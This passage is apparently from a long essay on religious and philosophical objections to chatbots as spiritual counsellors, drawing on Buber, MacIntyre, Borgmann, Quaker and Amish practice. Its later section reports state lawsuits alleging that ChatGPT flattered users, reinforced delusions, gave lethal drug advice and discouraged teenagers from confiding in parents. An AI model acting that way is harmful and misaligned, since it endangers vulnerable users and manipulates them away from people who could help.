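Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the book's main principle, that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, was harder to apply than Weizenbaum admitted. Voters, for example, are better off if the people counting their ballots treat them as anonymous. He also warned that the argument, pushed far enough, would mean preferring the worst human decision-maker to the best program. He was most annoyed that Weizenbaum seemed unwilling to give reasons. Weizenbaum had asked "Why does it have to be explained?" about the duty not to treat life as an object.

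### Buber, Weil and Darwall

Martin Buber, a Jewish philosopher born in Vienna, had already tried to explain it in 1923 in *I and Thou*, which describes two ways of relating to whatever one meets. In an I–It relation, a person observes, classifies or uses something. In an I–Thou relation, she addresses it with her whole being, and it affects her in return. Anna's pastor could think of her, perhaps accurately, as a tired woman of forty with a difficult brother, but while he was listing her qualities she would be an It to him. Buber thought nobody could avoid this for long, since every Thou becomes an It again.

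In a 1957 afterword, Buber applied the distinction to psychotherapy. A therapist who only analyses a patient may manage "some repairs", but to restore the whole person he must enter the relationship as a partner and experience it from the patient's side as well as his own. The patient need not do the same for him, and Buber thought the healing relationship would end if she did. He limited such mutuality even more strictly for pastors. So Anna's pastor must be someone she can affect, though he does not have to bring his troubles to her.

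The French philosopher Simone Weil emphasized how hard it is to listen. In a 1942 essay on school studies and the love of God, she describes attention as suspending one's own thoughts to receive what is there. She recalls a legend in which the Holy Grail will go to the first person who asks its wounded guardian, "What are you going through?" ELIZA, an early chatbot, could have printed that question, but for Weil it has value because the person asking has put his own concerns aside to hear the answer, which she considered rare and almost a miracle. Engineers also use the word "attention" for a calculation inside language models that sets how much each part of the text influences the treatment of the others, but the shared name does not show that the calculation is attention in Weil's sense.

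The idea of holding one another answerable comes from Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) he imagines a man standing on a woman's foot. She could point out that her pain is bad, which gives anyone who can stop it a reason to do so. Or she could demand that he move, claiming authority over him and treating him as a person who can recognise the claim and answer for ignoring it. If Anna's pastor tells her that she is not being selfish, and she later learns that he was only trying to get off the phone, she too can demand an explanation, and he may owe her an apology.

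Darwall's work supports the religious critics' claim that somebody should be answerable for advice, but not the claim that advice is worthless without such a person. He distinguishes demands from advice, since an adviser usually points to reasons that would hold whoever mentioned them. If Anna should apologise because she was cruel, a chatbot can tell her so as truly as a pastor can.

### The words of counsel without the act

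A critic can use these ideas to argue that counselling someone means attending to her, being open to being changed by her, and answering to her for what one has told her. On this argument, a chatbot does none of these things, so it gives Anna the words of counsel but does not counsel her.

So far this could be a dispute about a word, and Anna might happily use another one. The critic also needs to claim that the act is a constitutive good, part of what makes counsel valuable apart from the advice given. If Anna's friend had come over at two in the morning, made tea and said nothing useful, most people would think Anna had received something that a page of excellent advice under the door would not have given her.

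Anna can change a chatbot in some ways. What she types alters its replies, some products store notes about their users, and a company may train later models on her conversation. But a notebook also changes when she writes in it, whereas the friend might be sad for her, lie awake thinking about her own father, and ring him in the morning.

When a chatbot gives bad advice, it can print an apology, and a court may hold its maker liable. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum's work, cites his 1972 warning that no human being was any longer responsible for "what the machine says". Legal liability partly addresses that worry by giving Anna someone to sue, but nobody at the company has heard of her brother or given her their word about him.

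Many human counsellors fail the same test. A pastor who reads his email while Anna talks also gives her the words without the act, and Buchanan's warning about preferring the worst human being applies to him. But Anna can tell him to put the phone down, and he can be ashamed and start listening.

### Bodies and unwelcome advice

Religious writers often add that spiritual advice must come from someone with a body. *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor* (Wiseman, 2025) discusses spiritual direction, in which a person talks and prays about her life with a mature believer, often for years. Wiseman argues that posture, glances, tone and even the pace of breathing give words much of their meaning. He adds that people sometimes need only to be together, and asks, "Can one imagine enjoying a meaningful silence with a generative AI chatbot?"

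Better products could weaken the argument about tone and gesture. Chatbots can already speak, and people have long taken their troubles to telephone helplines, where neither side sees the other. Yet a helpline volunteer still has a body. She is tired, she can be in only one place, and she has chosen to spend part of her night on this call. Her body may matter more because it makes her presence a sacrifice than because of what it communicates.

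A human counsellor also has a life to draw on. James (2025), in *Looking for God in A.I. chatbots*, discusses the Vatican's remark about learning from an illness or a sunset and concludes that wisdom is "visceral". According to The New Republic, Weizenbaum made a similar point about an artificial companion on a panel at Davos two months before he died in 2008, saying "She was never a child" and "She has no history."

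People give good advice about things they have not lived through. Celibate priests counsel married couples, and a 25-year-old chaplain may sit with patients three times her age. Defenders of the argument can answer that the priest has been somebody's son and that the chaplain knows she will die. But if a chatbot's words about grief were as helpful as the chaplain's, her experience would not make her words better. It would only give her something in common with the patient, which some patients would value and others would not think about.

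Wiseman also argues that a spiritual adviser must sometimes say what a person does not want to hear. He expects chatbots to please people instead, partly because companies profit from satisfied customers, and this worry about incentives is serious. He adds that a program which predicts the most likely next words can produce only clichés and mistakes, and that no future version of the technology will overcome this. This second argument is bad, because models learn from the speeches of prophets as well as from clichéd writing, and nothing in their training prevents them from giving surprising or severe answers.

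In the Bible, King David takes another man's wife and arranges the man's death. The prophet Nathan tells him a story about a rich man who steals a poor man's only lamb, and when David condemns the thief, Nathan says, "You are the man." A chatbot could write that scene for Anna, with her as the thief, if it had grounds to. But Nathan risked the anger of a king who had already had someone killed, and David could not reword his question until he got a gentler answer. Human advisers are not always so brave. About four hundred prophets told a later king, Ahab, what he wanted to hear, and he hated the one prophet who did not.

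### Books, letters and feeling heard

People have turned to the Psalms at deathbeds for more than two thousand years, which suggests that books can console people and that comfort does not require a person who is present and attentive. Letters are easier to reconcile with such a requirement, because someone who writes to a grieving friend attends to that friend in particular, and the friend can write back.

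A book's author never attended to Anna, and if he is dead, she cannot change him. So by this argument, a book that consoles her has not counselled her. The critic can accept this without denying that the book consoled her. Buber even thought that a reader could meet a teacher who had died thousands of years ago by receiving one of his sayings as though he had just spoken it to her. With luck she would hear a voice, and recognise it in his other sayings. A chatbot's sentences have human sources too. Olah (2026), in *Address by Christopher Olah*, says that AI systems "are made from us, from our words". But a chatbot mixes the words of so many people that Anna could not hear any one of them in the way Buber describes.

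Unlike a psalm, a chatbot may also appear to listen and tell Anna that it is sorry about her father. *The Limits of Computation* notes that Weizenbaum objected to this pretence of sympathy. A developer could remove much of it by having the program avoid such phrases. The chatbot would then be more like a book that could answer questions, and the critic would have less to object to. The comparison with books therefore defends some uses of chatbots quite well, but it is weakest for companion products, whose makers sell the impression that somebody cares.

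Many users would say that this is what helps. After trying ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI's head of safety wrote that she "felt heard & warm", in a post that The New Republic reprints. Wiseman cites research by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which users of companion chatbots said the relationships were good for their social health. Those who thought the chatbots more conscious and humanlike reported more benefit. This is a difficulty for both sides, because users did feel comforted, but some of that comfort may have depended on a mistaken belief.

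A person can feel heard without being heard. If Anna poured out her troubles over the phone while her friend murmured agreement and watched television, she would feel heard, and would feel cheated when she found out. She is not cheated by her chatbot, because she knows what it is. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew she was talking to a program, but she still wanted privacy. Buber's account of small children offers an explanation. They want so much to relate to someone that they start conversations with toy bears and even kettles, and imagine the life these things lack. Adults may do the same with a chatbot, deliberately and without being fooled.

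The reports of comfort do not refute the argument, and neither would a trial showing that chatbots make people less lonely, because the critic's claim is about what happened, not how it felt. The reports do show that the words alone can be worth having, as Leo XIV concedes. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* calls the concession "wrong-headed", but denying that the words ever help would mean telling many users they are wrong about their own relief.

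### Prayer to someone who is not bodily present

Believers who say that counsel requires a body have a particular difficulty, because many believers would also say that God counsels them in prayer. Jews and Muslims pray to a God who has no body. Christians believe that God became a man, but they cannot see his face or hear his tone of voice when they pray.

The requirement that a counsellor be open to change is even harder to defend. Aquinas taught that God is unchangeable, and that people pray to obtain what God has decided to give through their prayers, not to change his decisions. Anyone who agrees with Aquinas must either restrict the requirement to human counsellors or give it up. The requirement that a counsellor be answerable is also hard to apply to God. When Job demands that God account for his suffering, God answers him out of a whirlwind but doesn't explain it.

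Believers will not give up the claim that somebody hears their prayers. For Buber, God is the eternal Thou, whom people address in every other Thou they meet. An atheist thinks that nobody hears, and may suspect that prayer works as ELIZA did, with the worshipper supplying both halves of the conversation. But both agree that prayer is a relationship only if someone is listening, and is otherwise at best a useful exercise.

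The example of prayer therefore considerably weakens the argument from the body but doesn't affect the argument from attention. It also makes the whole case depend heavily on whether anyone is there when Anna talks to the chatbot.

### What Leo XIV says is unknown, and what he denies

In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", and that their internal representations and computational processes "remain, at present, unknown". In paragraph 99 he flatly denies that they feel or understand anything. *Cultivated, Not Built*, an AI-generated reply to the Pope, calls the change of tone between the two paragraphs "the seam". *Will the Pope Owe an Apology to AI?* complains that he offers no argument for the denial, although he apologises in the same encyclical for a moral error that the Church defended for centuries.

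The two paragraphs do not strictly contradict each other. A person who does not know how a watch works can still be sure that it is never hungry, because she knows that only living things get hungry. In the same way, Leo XIV could know that a model feels nothing without knowing how it works, provided he had a general reason to think that nothing of its kind could feel. He does not give one in paragraph 99. In *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (National Catholic Register, 2026), the Catholic philosopher Joshua Hochschild lists three reasons that Leo could have used. The first is the Church's teaching that God directly creates each human soul. The second is the argument, made by philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle, that a human being is a single whole of body and soul, whose power to grasp general concepts goes beyond anything physical. The third is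 the common-sense view that a thermostat does not feel the temperature.

Each reason has opponents. Hochschild, in the National Catholic Register, admits that common sense no longer settles much, because people in the technology industry have a different common sense. At the encyclical's launch, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported that his team finds internal states in its models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he said he did not know what that meant. "Functionally" means that these states play something like the part that the emotions play in people. According to functionalism, whatever plays the whole part of a mental state is that state, whether in a brain or a computer. Kravcenko, in *SSE Riga Associate Professor Dmitrijs Kravcenko on §99 of Magnifica Humanitas*, calls this the mainstream view in the philosophy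 of mind. Many philosophers reject it, and even those who accept it can deny that present chatbots are organised in the right way to have mental states.

The appeal to souls is less decisive than it appears. In *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Long (2026) discusses Brian Cutter, a Catholic philosopher who accepts that thinking requires a soul but argues that future AI systems might have one. Cutter says that if intelligent aliens landed and behaved much as people do, it would be unreasonable to rule out that God had given them souls, despite their different bodies and history. He also suggests that God gives a soul to whatever is fit to use one, and that this fitness depends on how a thing is organised and what it can do. A Catholic can dispute both arguments. But if Cutter is even possibly right, Leo XIV went further than Catholic doctrine required when he wrote in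 paragraph 233 that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience.

This uncertainty affects some of the claims in paragraph 99 more than others. Anyone can confirm that a chatbot has no human body and has never had a friend die. No one at present holds a chatbot responsible for consequences, which is a fact about human institutions and does not depend on what goes on inside the model. Only the claims that a chatbot does not feel or understand need an argument, and the case about counsel relies most on those claims.

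A more cautious critic could say only that Anna has no good reason to believe the chatbot attends to her. When her friend says "I'm so sorry", the words are evidence of sympathy, because people who feel nothing often do not bother to say them. A chatbot would write such words whether or not it felt anything, including in a reply to the Pope. On this version of the argument, Anna still gets words of counsel, but nobody can tell her whether the chatbot performed the act of counselling.

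### If a chatbot had a mind

If researchers somehow established that Anna's chatbot was conscious, the claim that it cannot attend to her would be open to doubt, but not necessarily false. A person who reads a letter of condolence aloud in a language she does not know is conscious, but she is not consoling anyone. To attend to Anna, the chatbot would also have to understand what she had typed and care about it.

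Whether Anna could change the chatbot would depend on how the company had designed it. If it kept no memory of the conversation, any sympathy it felt would end when the conversation did. One model also holds very many conversations at the same time, so it would be hard to say who had listened to her. Even if the chatbot had a mind, Weizenbaum's point about childhood would still hold, and it still could not sit beside her father's bed. It also would not be a judge under Deuteronomy, which was Mann's objection to rulings by machine.

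The argument from answerability would survive best. To answer to Anna for its advice, even a chatbot with a mind would need to be there when she came back and be able to keep a promise or make amends. A company can replace a model overnight, and the new model could not apologise for the old one's advice, just as a new pastor cannot repent of his predecessor's sermons. But this gap can be closed without giving the machine a mind. A congregation that offered its members a chatbot could name a minister to read the conversations they chose to share, ring them afterwards, and take the blame for bad advice.

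A conscious chatbot would also bring a new difficulty, because it would be on call all night for anyone who paid, unable to leave or to say that it had had enough. Anna would be using something that could be a Thou as an It. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum protested against the idea that people are machines by asking, "How does one insult a machine?" He assumed that no one could. If he was wrong about some future chatbot, its users would have to think about what they owed it.

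## The argument for keeping counsel and problem-solving in communities

Some critics believe that a community should work through its members' troubles together, a belief that havruta, shura and the sangha each express in some form. They would count it as a loss if Anna's pastor listened closely, answered for his advice and helped her understand it, but her Thursday study group never learned that her father was dying. This objection applies to private therapists and advice columns as well as chatbots.

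Joshua Arnold gives a Christian version of this argument in The Washington Stand's *AI Cannot Replace the Church* (2025). He writes that believers who turn to chatbots for counselling lose the wisdom God has given to their fellow church members, as well as those members' prayers. Several writers have offered reasons that don't depend on believing that God distributes wisdom in this way.

### Giving and receiving care

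The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), excerpted by For Work / Against Work, that people become able to think for themselves only by depending on others. A small child does whatever she most wants. The adults who look after her teach her that she can have a reason to do something else, and they put up with a great deal while she learns. Grown-ups still need friends to tell them when they are fooling themselves, and illness or old age makes many of them dependent again, like Anna's father.

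MacIntyre concludes that people need both the virtues of an independent reasoner and virtues that help them admit how much they rely on others. They can acquire and use both only in "social relationships of giving and receiving". According to For Work / Against Work, he calls such relationships "constitutive means" to a good life, meaning that they help people live well and are also part of living well.

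People in these relationships don't keep track of who owes whom. A neighbour who drove Anna's father to hospital all spring may never need a lift, and Anna may one day get help from someone for whom she has done nothing. Bernacchio (2018), in *Networks of Giving and Receiving in an Organizational Context*, explains that members treat one another's needs as reasons to act. MacIntyre thinks a community flourishes to the extent that its members do this, according to another passage in For Work / Against Work. When Anna takes her need to a chatbot, her study group doesn't know about it, so nobody there has a reason to act.

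This argument is most convincing when applied to children. Anna can already reason for herself, and one night with a chatbot will not undo that. But MacIntyre's account also covers the help she gives others. A chatbot can help her every night for years, but she would never get to help it in return, as she could a person who needed a lift to hospital.

People often learn to give counsel because somebody asks them before they feel ready. *Caring for one another*, a chapter of the British Quakers' official handbook, tells of Beatrice Saxon Snell, who was appalled when her meeting asked her to become an elder. She took her doubts to an older woman she respected, who let her talk herself out and then said, "My dear, we have to take what we can get." A congregation with excellent chatbots would have less need to ask people who feel unready, and someone like Snell might never find out that she could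 do the work.

### When only the answer arrives

The American philosopher Albert Borgmann worried about what people lose when technology gives them a result without the activity that used to produce it. In his best-known example, a fireplace warmed a house but also required people to gather wood and tend the fire, and gave the family somewhere to sit together. A thermostat supplies only the warmth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains that he called the warmth a commodity and the thermostat a device, because it hides how the warmth is produced. He called things like the hearth "focal", from the Latin word for hearth, and the activities around them focal practices.

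Most critics of consumption object to its side effects, such as damage to the environment or time taken from family and religion. Borgmann (2000), in *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, argues that consuming commodities makes people less engaged with the world even if it has no side effects. The fear that chatbots will take people's time away from congregations is about a side effect, but Borgmann's complaint would apply even if congregations lost no time to chatbots.

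Chatbots fit Borgmann's description of a device very well. They give an answer at once and almost anywhere, and even their developers only partly understand how. If Anna had told her study group about the quarrel, she would have had to find a way to begin. Somebody might have cried or said something tactless, and somebody else would have brought her a casserole. The chatbot gave her only the advice, and on Borgmann's view she missed something valuable by getting it without the group.

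Borgmann did not want to abolish devices. He distinguished good burdens, such as cooking for friends, from bad ones, such as cholera. Lying awake with a question about chemotherapy seems a bad burden, and nobody should have to bear it for the sake of fellowship. Explaining oneself to a brother may be a good one. But Borgmann offers no clear rule for telling them apart, and the people who carry a burden may judge it differently from those who benefit. In the past, he writes, a family had no dinner unless "some (female) member of the family" cooked it. If the same few women do most of a congregation's listening, they might welcome a device that did some of it.

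Devices can also bring people together. A reviewer in Christianity Today (2004) used the term "focal devices" for cars and expensive kitchen ranges, which attract attention and start conversations. A chatbot could be one if Anna's group asked it a question on Thursday and spent the evening arguing about the answer. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, a theological essay that applies Borgmann's ideas to language models, also holds that much depends on the user. A mechanic who restores old cars knows what every part does, so he drives with an understanding that most motorists lack. On this view, Anna's use of a chatbot matters less than her consulting it alone and then treating the matter as closed.

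### Who makes the rules

The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick approaches the question through politics in The Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, an essay prompted by an AI Jesus in a Swiss church. He thinks the usual objections to AI, that it makes mistakes and that people will lose their skills, are correct but feel like quibbles. A friend of his who was writing a biography said "I would rather die" when Kaebnick asked whether he had considered letting AI write it.

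Kaebnick had met a similar problem as a journal editor, when he and editors of other bioethics journals discussed whether language models could write, review or edit articles for them. They agreed that the models could do much of this, sometimes better than people. But they decided that their main purpose was to bring people into a conversation about moral questions, and that producing good articles came second. Companies often promise to keep "humans in the loop" to catch the machine's errors, but for these editors, having people there was "itself the primary good".

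He then argues that morality works like democracy. Just as a law is legitimate only if citizens collectively authorise it, moral rules need the endorsement of the people who live under them. That endorsement means little unless people have thought about the rules together, so they must author morality collectively.

But people can endorse rules they did not write. Legislators vote for bills that officials drafted, and a community could adopt a rule a chatbot suggested, provided its members had really discussed it. Kaebnick could probably accept this, since he doesn't object to visitors using the AI Jesus to search theological texts and think more clearly, as long as it doesn't take over their thinking.

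Religious critics have a bigger problem with Kaebnick's argument, because many of them believe that morality comes from God. They can still say that God left people to interpret and apply the rules together, as the rabbis did when they outvoted the heavenly voice. That gives them a reason not to leave the job to chatbots, though it differs from Kaebnick's.

Anna wanted to know who should apologise first, and she was not trying to write a rule either. But people work out what brothers and sisters owe one another largely by talking about cases like hers, and their sense of what is fair changes as they talk. If millions of people used the same few models to settle their quarrels, that sense might change without anyone having argued for the change.

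The Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which Leo XIV applies to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, also concerns who decides. In the classic statement of the principle, from 1931, Pope Pius XI said it was wrong to take from individuals what they can do for themselves and give it to the community, or for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do. A company that makes its chatbot slightly more likely to recommend cutting off a difficult relative changes the advice many families receive without giving them a say.

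Subsidiarity gives Anna's study group less authority than one might expect, however, because Pius began with the individual. Anna should decide about the apology, and her father should decide about his treatment if he still can. If he can't, that decision falls to the family and his doctors. The group comes after all of them. This is a good reason for Anna to ring her brother before she talks to anyone else, including her friends on Thursday. The principle also applies more to who should control a chatbot than to whether she may consult one, since she remains free to ignore the answer.

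### A Quaker clearness committee

The Quakers, a Christian movement that began in seventeenth-century England, use clearness committees to help members make decisions without deciding for them. They first used these committees before weddings, when a few members checked that the couple had no conflicting obligations. In many Quaker meetings, as their congregations are called, members can now ask for a committee when they face other hard choices.

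Anna would start by speaking to the people responsible for pastoral care in her meeting. Quakers in Britain recommend inviting four or five trusted members, who need not be close to the matter. In QuakerSpeak's *How to Have a Quaker Clearness Committee*, Gil George looks for good listeners who don't tend to give advice, and Cherice Bock avoids people so close to the person seeking help that the decision would affect them. This would rule out Anna's brother. Before the committee met, Anna would write a page or two about the problem and the choices she saw.

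In *The Clearness Committee*, the writer and teacher Parker Palmer describes a two-hour session. It begins in silence. When Anna is ready, she takes ten or fifteen minutes to explain the problem. After that, the members may speak only to ask her honest, open questions. They may not advise her, recommend a book or tell her about their own fathers. Palmer considers a question honest and open if the person asking it could not possibly anticipate the answer, so a member may ask "What did you mean when you said 'frustrated'?" but not "Didn't you feel angry?" Anna may decline to answer anything, and nobody hurries to fill a silence. George has sat through silences of twenty minutes and of three hours.

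About fifteen minutes before the end, someone asks Anna whether she would like the members to describe what they have heard and seen. Bock says a member might mention that someone's eyes lit up at one of the options. In the last five minutes, the members tell Anna what they admire in her. Anyone who took notes gives them to her, and afterwards nobody mentions the problem to her unless she brings it up.

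Palmer attributes the ban on advice to the Quaker belief that everyone has an inner teacher and that neither clergy nor therapists are authorities on life's deepest questions. The committee therefore avoids Kant's complaint about pastors who act as other people's consciences, because its members give Anna their time and attention but she does the judging. Some other committees do make judgments. Pat Moyer told QuakerSpeak that she had served on some that found couples were not clear to marry.

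A developer could program a chatbot to follow nearly all of Palmer's rules. It might follow them better than a group of Quakers would, because it has no stories of its own to hold back. Anna would still have answered good questions, but five people would not have given up an evening to hear about her father. George says that even when no clarity comes, people feel held in love by the community, which makes the uncertainty less frightening.

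The method takes days to arrange, and Anna needed help that night. Palmer says it does not suit extremely fragile people or extremely delicate problems, and can do harm if done badly. A commenter on the QuakerSpeak video described being hurt by a clearness process that had become mixed up with a dispute, and said it had led to an estrangement from the local meeting.

### How sensible choices could empty a congregation

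Anna was sensible to let her friends sleep. The worry is what happens if everyone in her congregation does the same, which an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose the congregation has 100 members, and each seeks counsel ten times a year. If they take all 1,000 requests to one another, each member also gives counsel ten times a year on average. If 60 percent of the requests go to chatbots, that average falls to four. No one has decided to stop helping, and Anna's conversation removed only one request. But people who get less practice may become worse at listening, and then more members will prefer the chatbot. Arnold similarly predicts in The Washington Stand that if churches use electronic tools to replace what members do for one another, believers will feel less need to change and will grow less.

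How far this goes depends on how strongly people react to worse counsel. Suppose that for every 10 percent of their old practice that members have lost, a further 2 percent of all requests go to chatbots the next year, on top of the original 60 percent. The chatbots' share then rises to 72 percent in the second year and about 74 percent in the third, and settles at 75 percent, with members still counseling one another two or three times a year each. If the further loss is 5 percent instead of 2, the share reaches 90 percent in the second year, and by the third the members have stopped asking one another. In this example, they eventually stop whenever the figure is 4 percent or more. Nobody knows what the figure would be in a real congregation.

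The example also assumes that members would otherwise have taken these requests to one another. If Anna would have told nobody, her friends lost nothing when she turned to the chatbot, and only research on displacement can show how common that is. The example further assumes that everyone does an equal share of the listening. If five people handled 600 of the 1,000 requests, each would have 120. After a 60 percent drop, each would still have 48, or about one a week. That is plenty of practice, and the lighter load might be a relief.

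Some requests matter more than others. If chatbots took only the easy ones, a member might learn more from four serious conversations than from ten about how to word an email. But someone who has asked a friend about an email may find it easier to ring her later about a dying father. If a chatbot often sent people to one another, as Marcos Cruz would like, they could again take some of their requests to each other.

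### The parish that did not keep bees

Chatbots could even strengthen a community by saving its members' time for the conversations that need them. In *Discernment, Critical Thinking, and AI*, Peter Levenstrong (2026) gives an example from St Gregory's, the San Francisco church where he is a priest. He wanted the parish to keep bees and had planned how to use the honey and wax in worship. He asked ChatGPT to research what it would take. While reading its report on equipment, maintenance, the seasons and safety, he realised that one of the church's roofs would be ideal. But the parish had no way onto the roof, and building a safe one would cost too much. He dropped the idea after several conversations with parishioners and the rector.

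Levenstrong believes the research saved weeks of meetings that would have reached the same conclusion and worn down everyone's enthusiasm. He insists that people, not ChatGPT, decided whether the parish should keep bees, by weighing "a lovely idea against a real budget and a real building". Kaebnick accepts this kind of aid.

A follower of Borgmann might wonder what would have happened at those meetings. Someone might have had a garden, or two people who had never spoken might have found they both wanted to grow vegetables. Still, most people who have sat on a parish committee will sympathise with Levenstrong.

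His example is less helpful in Anna's case. He says, following Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, that discernment is a choice between options that both look good. Once the parish knew about the roof, it had little left to discern. Anna would still have to choose between more treatment and a hospice after learning every medical fact, and she and her brother might need several long conversations to decide.

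### Amish limits on technology

A member who feared for her congregation could do little to protect it by refusing to use chatbots herself. She would bear all the inconvenience, and her friends would get at most ten more requests for help a year between them. The congregation would have to agree on a response, and the Amish have long experience of making such collective decisions.

The Amish are Christians who live plainly and keep some distance from the modern world. They have about 2,600 churches in the United States, and each decides which technologies its members may use, as the journalist Erik German reports in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). They consider a technology's effect on the community as well as its usefulness. An Amish man who works near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, told The New York Times that "not using cars is a way of keeping us together" (reprinted in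 Amish America's *NYT*). In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Amish leaders told the researcher Lindsay Emms that they worried new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose in their communities. MacIntyre would have understood this worry, since people who can manage without their neighbours have less reason to feel that their neighbours need them.

German visited Holmes County, Ohio, where some Amish businessmen now use ChatGPT, mostly for work such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. The church of one of them, Daniel Wengerd, bars smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. Wengerd, a minister, helped make those decisions. *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, by Maggie Harrison Dupré, reports that his cousin Ian, who runs a metal-fabrication company with about 30 employees, said he would have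 to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

Her headline makes the change sound bigger than it is. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports a local historian's estimate that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online, and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, fewer than 2,000 would have tried it.

The limits seem to affect when people turn to chatbots. John Wengerd, who is 19, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot things, "so the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips". He would have found it much harder to have a conversation like Anna's at two in the morning. His church didn't need to forbid such conversations because it had already limited internet use mostly to the workplace.

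But rules about equipment can fail to cover new uses of it. John's brother Lewis needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer to hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on the flip phone his church permits. He could call the same number for advice about a broken engagement.

Some of the use is personal. Daniel Wengerd had ChatGPT help him write a Valentine's note to his wife, Mary Ellen, who read it and thought, "This is so not my husband." *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* is particularly critical of people who let technology stand in for their own presence in writing, and a love letter is a clear case. Mary Ellen told German that she knew the intent was right. Weeks later, the whole family was still teasing Daniel about it after church.

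### Communities that fail people

The Amish can also expel and shun baptised members who break the rules. A community strong enough to resist a technology can also make life miserable for someone who does not fit in, and people with a secret have good reason to fear it. In a passage quoted in For Work / Against Work, MacIntyre acknowledged that relationships of giving and receiving generally also express "established hierarchies of power", and that those who hold the power often use it in ways that keep others from what is good for them.

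Churches have sometimes terribly failed people who took their troubles to their community, as the communal argument recommends. In 2022, independent investigators reported that senior Southern Baptist leaders had for years ignored or resisted people who came to them about sexual abuse by ministers.

The maker of Text With Jesus, an app whose chatbots imitate biblical characters and pastors, says it lets people ask questions they might hesitate to raise elsewhere. Arnold replies that a church is not, and should not be, known for ease and anonymity, but is a safer place for such questions because God's love is at work in it. In the same article he says churches must guard their witness, even if that means dissociating from members who persist in sin without repenting. A woman who is unsure whether her church would call her relationship a sin might sensibly ask a chatbot first, because it cannot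 expel her.

Defenders of community can say that the remedy for a bad congregation is a better congregation. A chatbot cannot give an abused woman a spare room or sit beside her in court. But it might help her recognize the abuse and tell her where to find a lawyer or a refuge. A congregation that protected her abuser may have nobody willing to do that.

Even kind communities neglect people. Quakers in Britain acknowledge in a 1986 statement that "we do not always adequately support one another". If the people in Anna's study group changed the subject whenever anyone mentioned death, she would lose much less by staying away on Thursday.

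The communal argument also applies to people who have no study group, because MacIntyre included strangers in giving and receiving. Bernacchio explains that one of the virtues in MacIntyre's account, *misericordia* or mercy, responds to urgent need, and that such need can give a person a stronger reason to help a stranger than to help a relative. On this view, a congregation that preaches against chatbots has a duty to find the lonely people on its own street. Until it does, an isolated person who gives up chatbots on its advice is left without company.

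## Which objections remain if a chatbot does no harm

Most public criticism of chatbots comes from people who want safer products. Imagining that these critics got everything they asked for helps us see which religious objections were really about safety.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Iowa's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son he could safely take the combination of drugs that killed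 him (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

RAND researchers analysed 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with AI reinforced a user's delusional beliefs. Some of these beliefs were religious, with users thinking they were in touch with the universe or a higher power.

Other complaints concern secrecy and privacy. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to tell it personal things and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Montana accuses OpenAI of harvesting minors' data and precise locations without consent, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

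The states also object to the chatbot's manner, arguing that OpenAI built dependency by making ChatGPT flatter its users and imitate human emotion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, calling it a "fake friend." The states object to the imitation because it deceives customers and keeps them typing. Leo XIV's worry about simulated care sounds similar, but it did not depend on deception.

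OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier incidents. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections do not work as intended. The courts have not yet ruled on these disputes.

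The attorneys general want penalties, deletion of data and court orders that would make OpenAI change the product, but they do not want people to stop using it. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said AI would cure cancer but "it can't hurt our children." The attorneys general and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagree about how much harm is tolerable. Altman had recently told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Bird answered that she and her colleagues refused to accept that.

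### The harmless chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that makes no factual errors and never flatters. Only the user can read her conversations, and she is happier with the chatbot than without it. Seven of the objections that religious critics raise would apply to this chatbot to different degrees.

| Objection | What happens to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bad theology | Mostly vanishes | The chatbot makes no errors, but believers still dispute who may settle an open question. |
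| Dependence | Changes form | Users suffer no distress, but they still rely on something a company controls. |
| Weakened community | Changes form | Users are happier, but the people around them may not be. |
| Lost moral understanding | Survives for some uses | Someone who accepts a correct verdict without the reasons still does not understand it. |
| Absence of a person | Survives | Accuracy and privacy do not put anybody at the other end. |
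| Undelegable prayer | Survives | A program that writes a perfect prayer has still not prayed it. |
| Idolatry | Survives and may grow stronger | People can more easily trust a reliable chatbot too much. |

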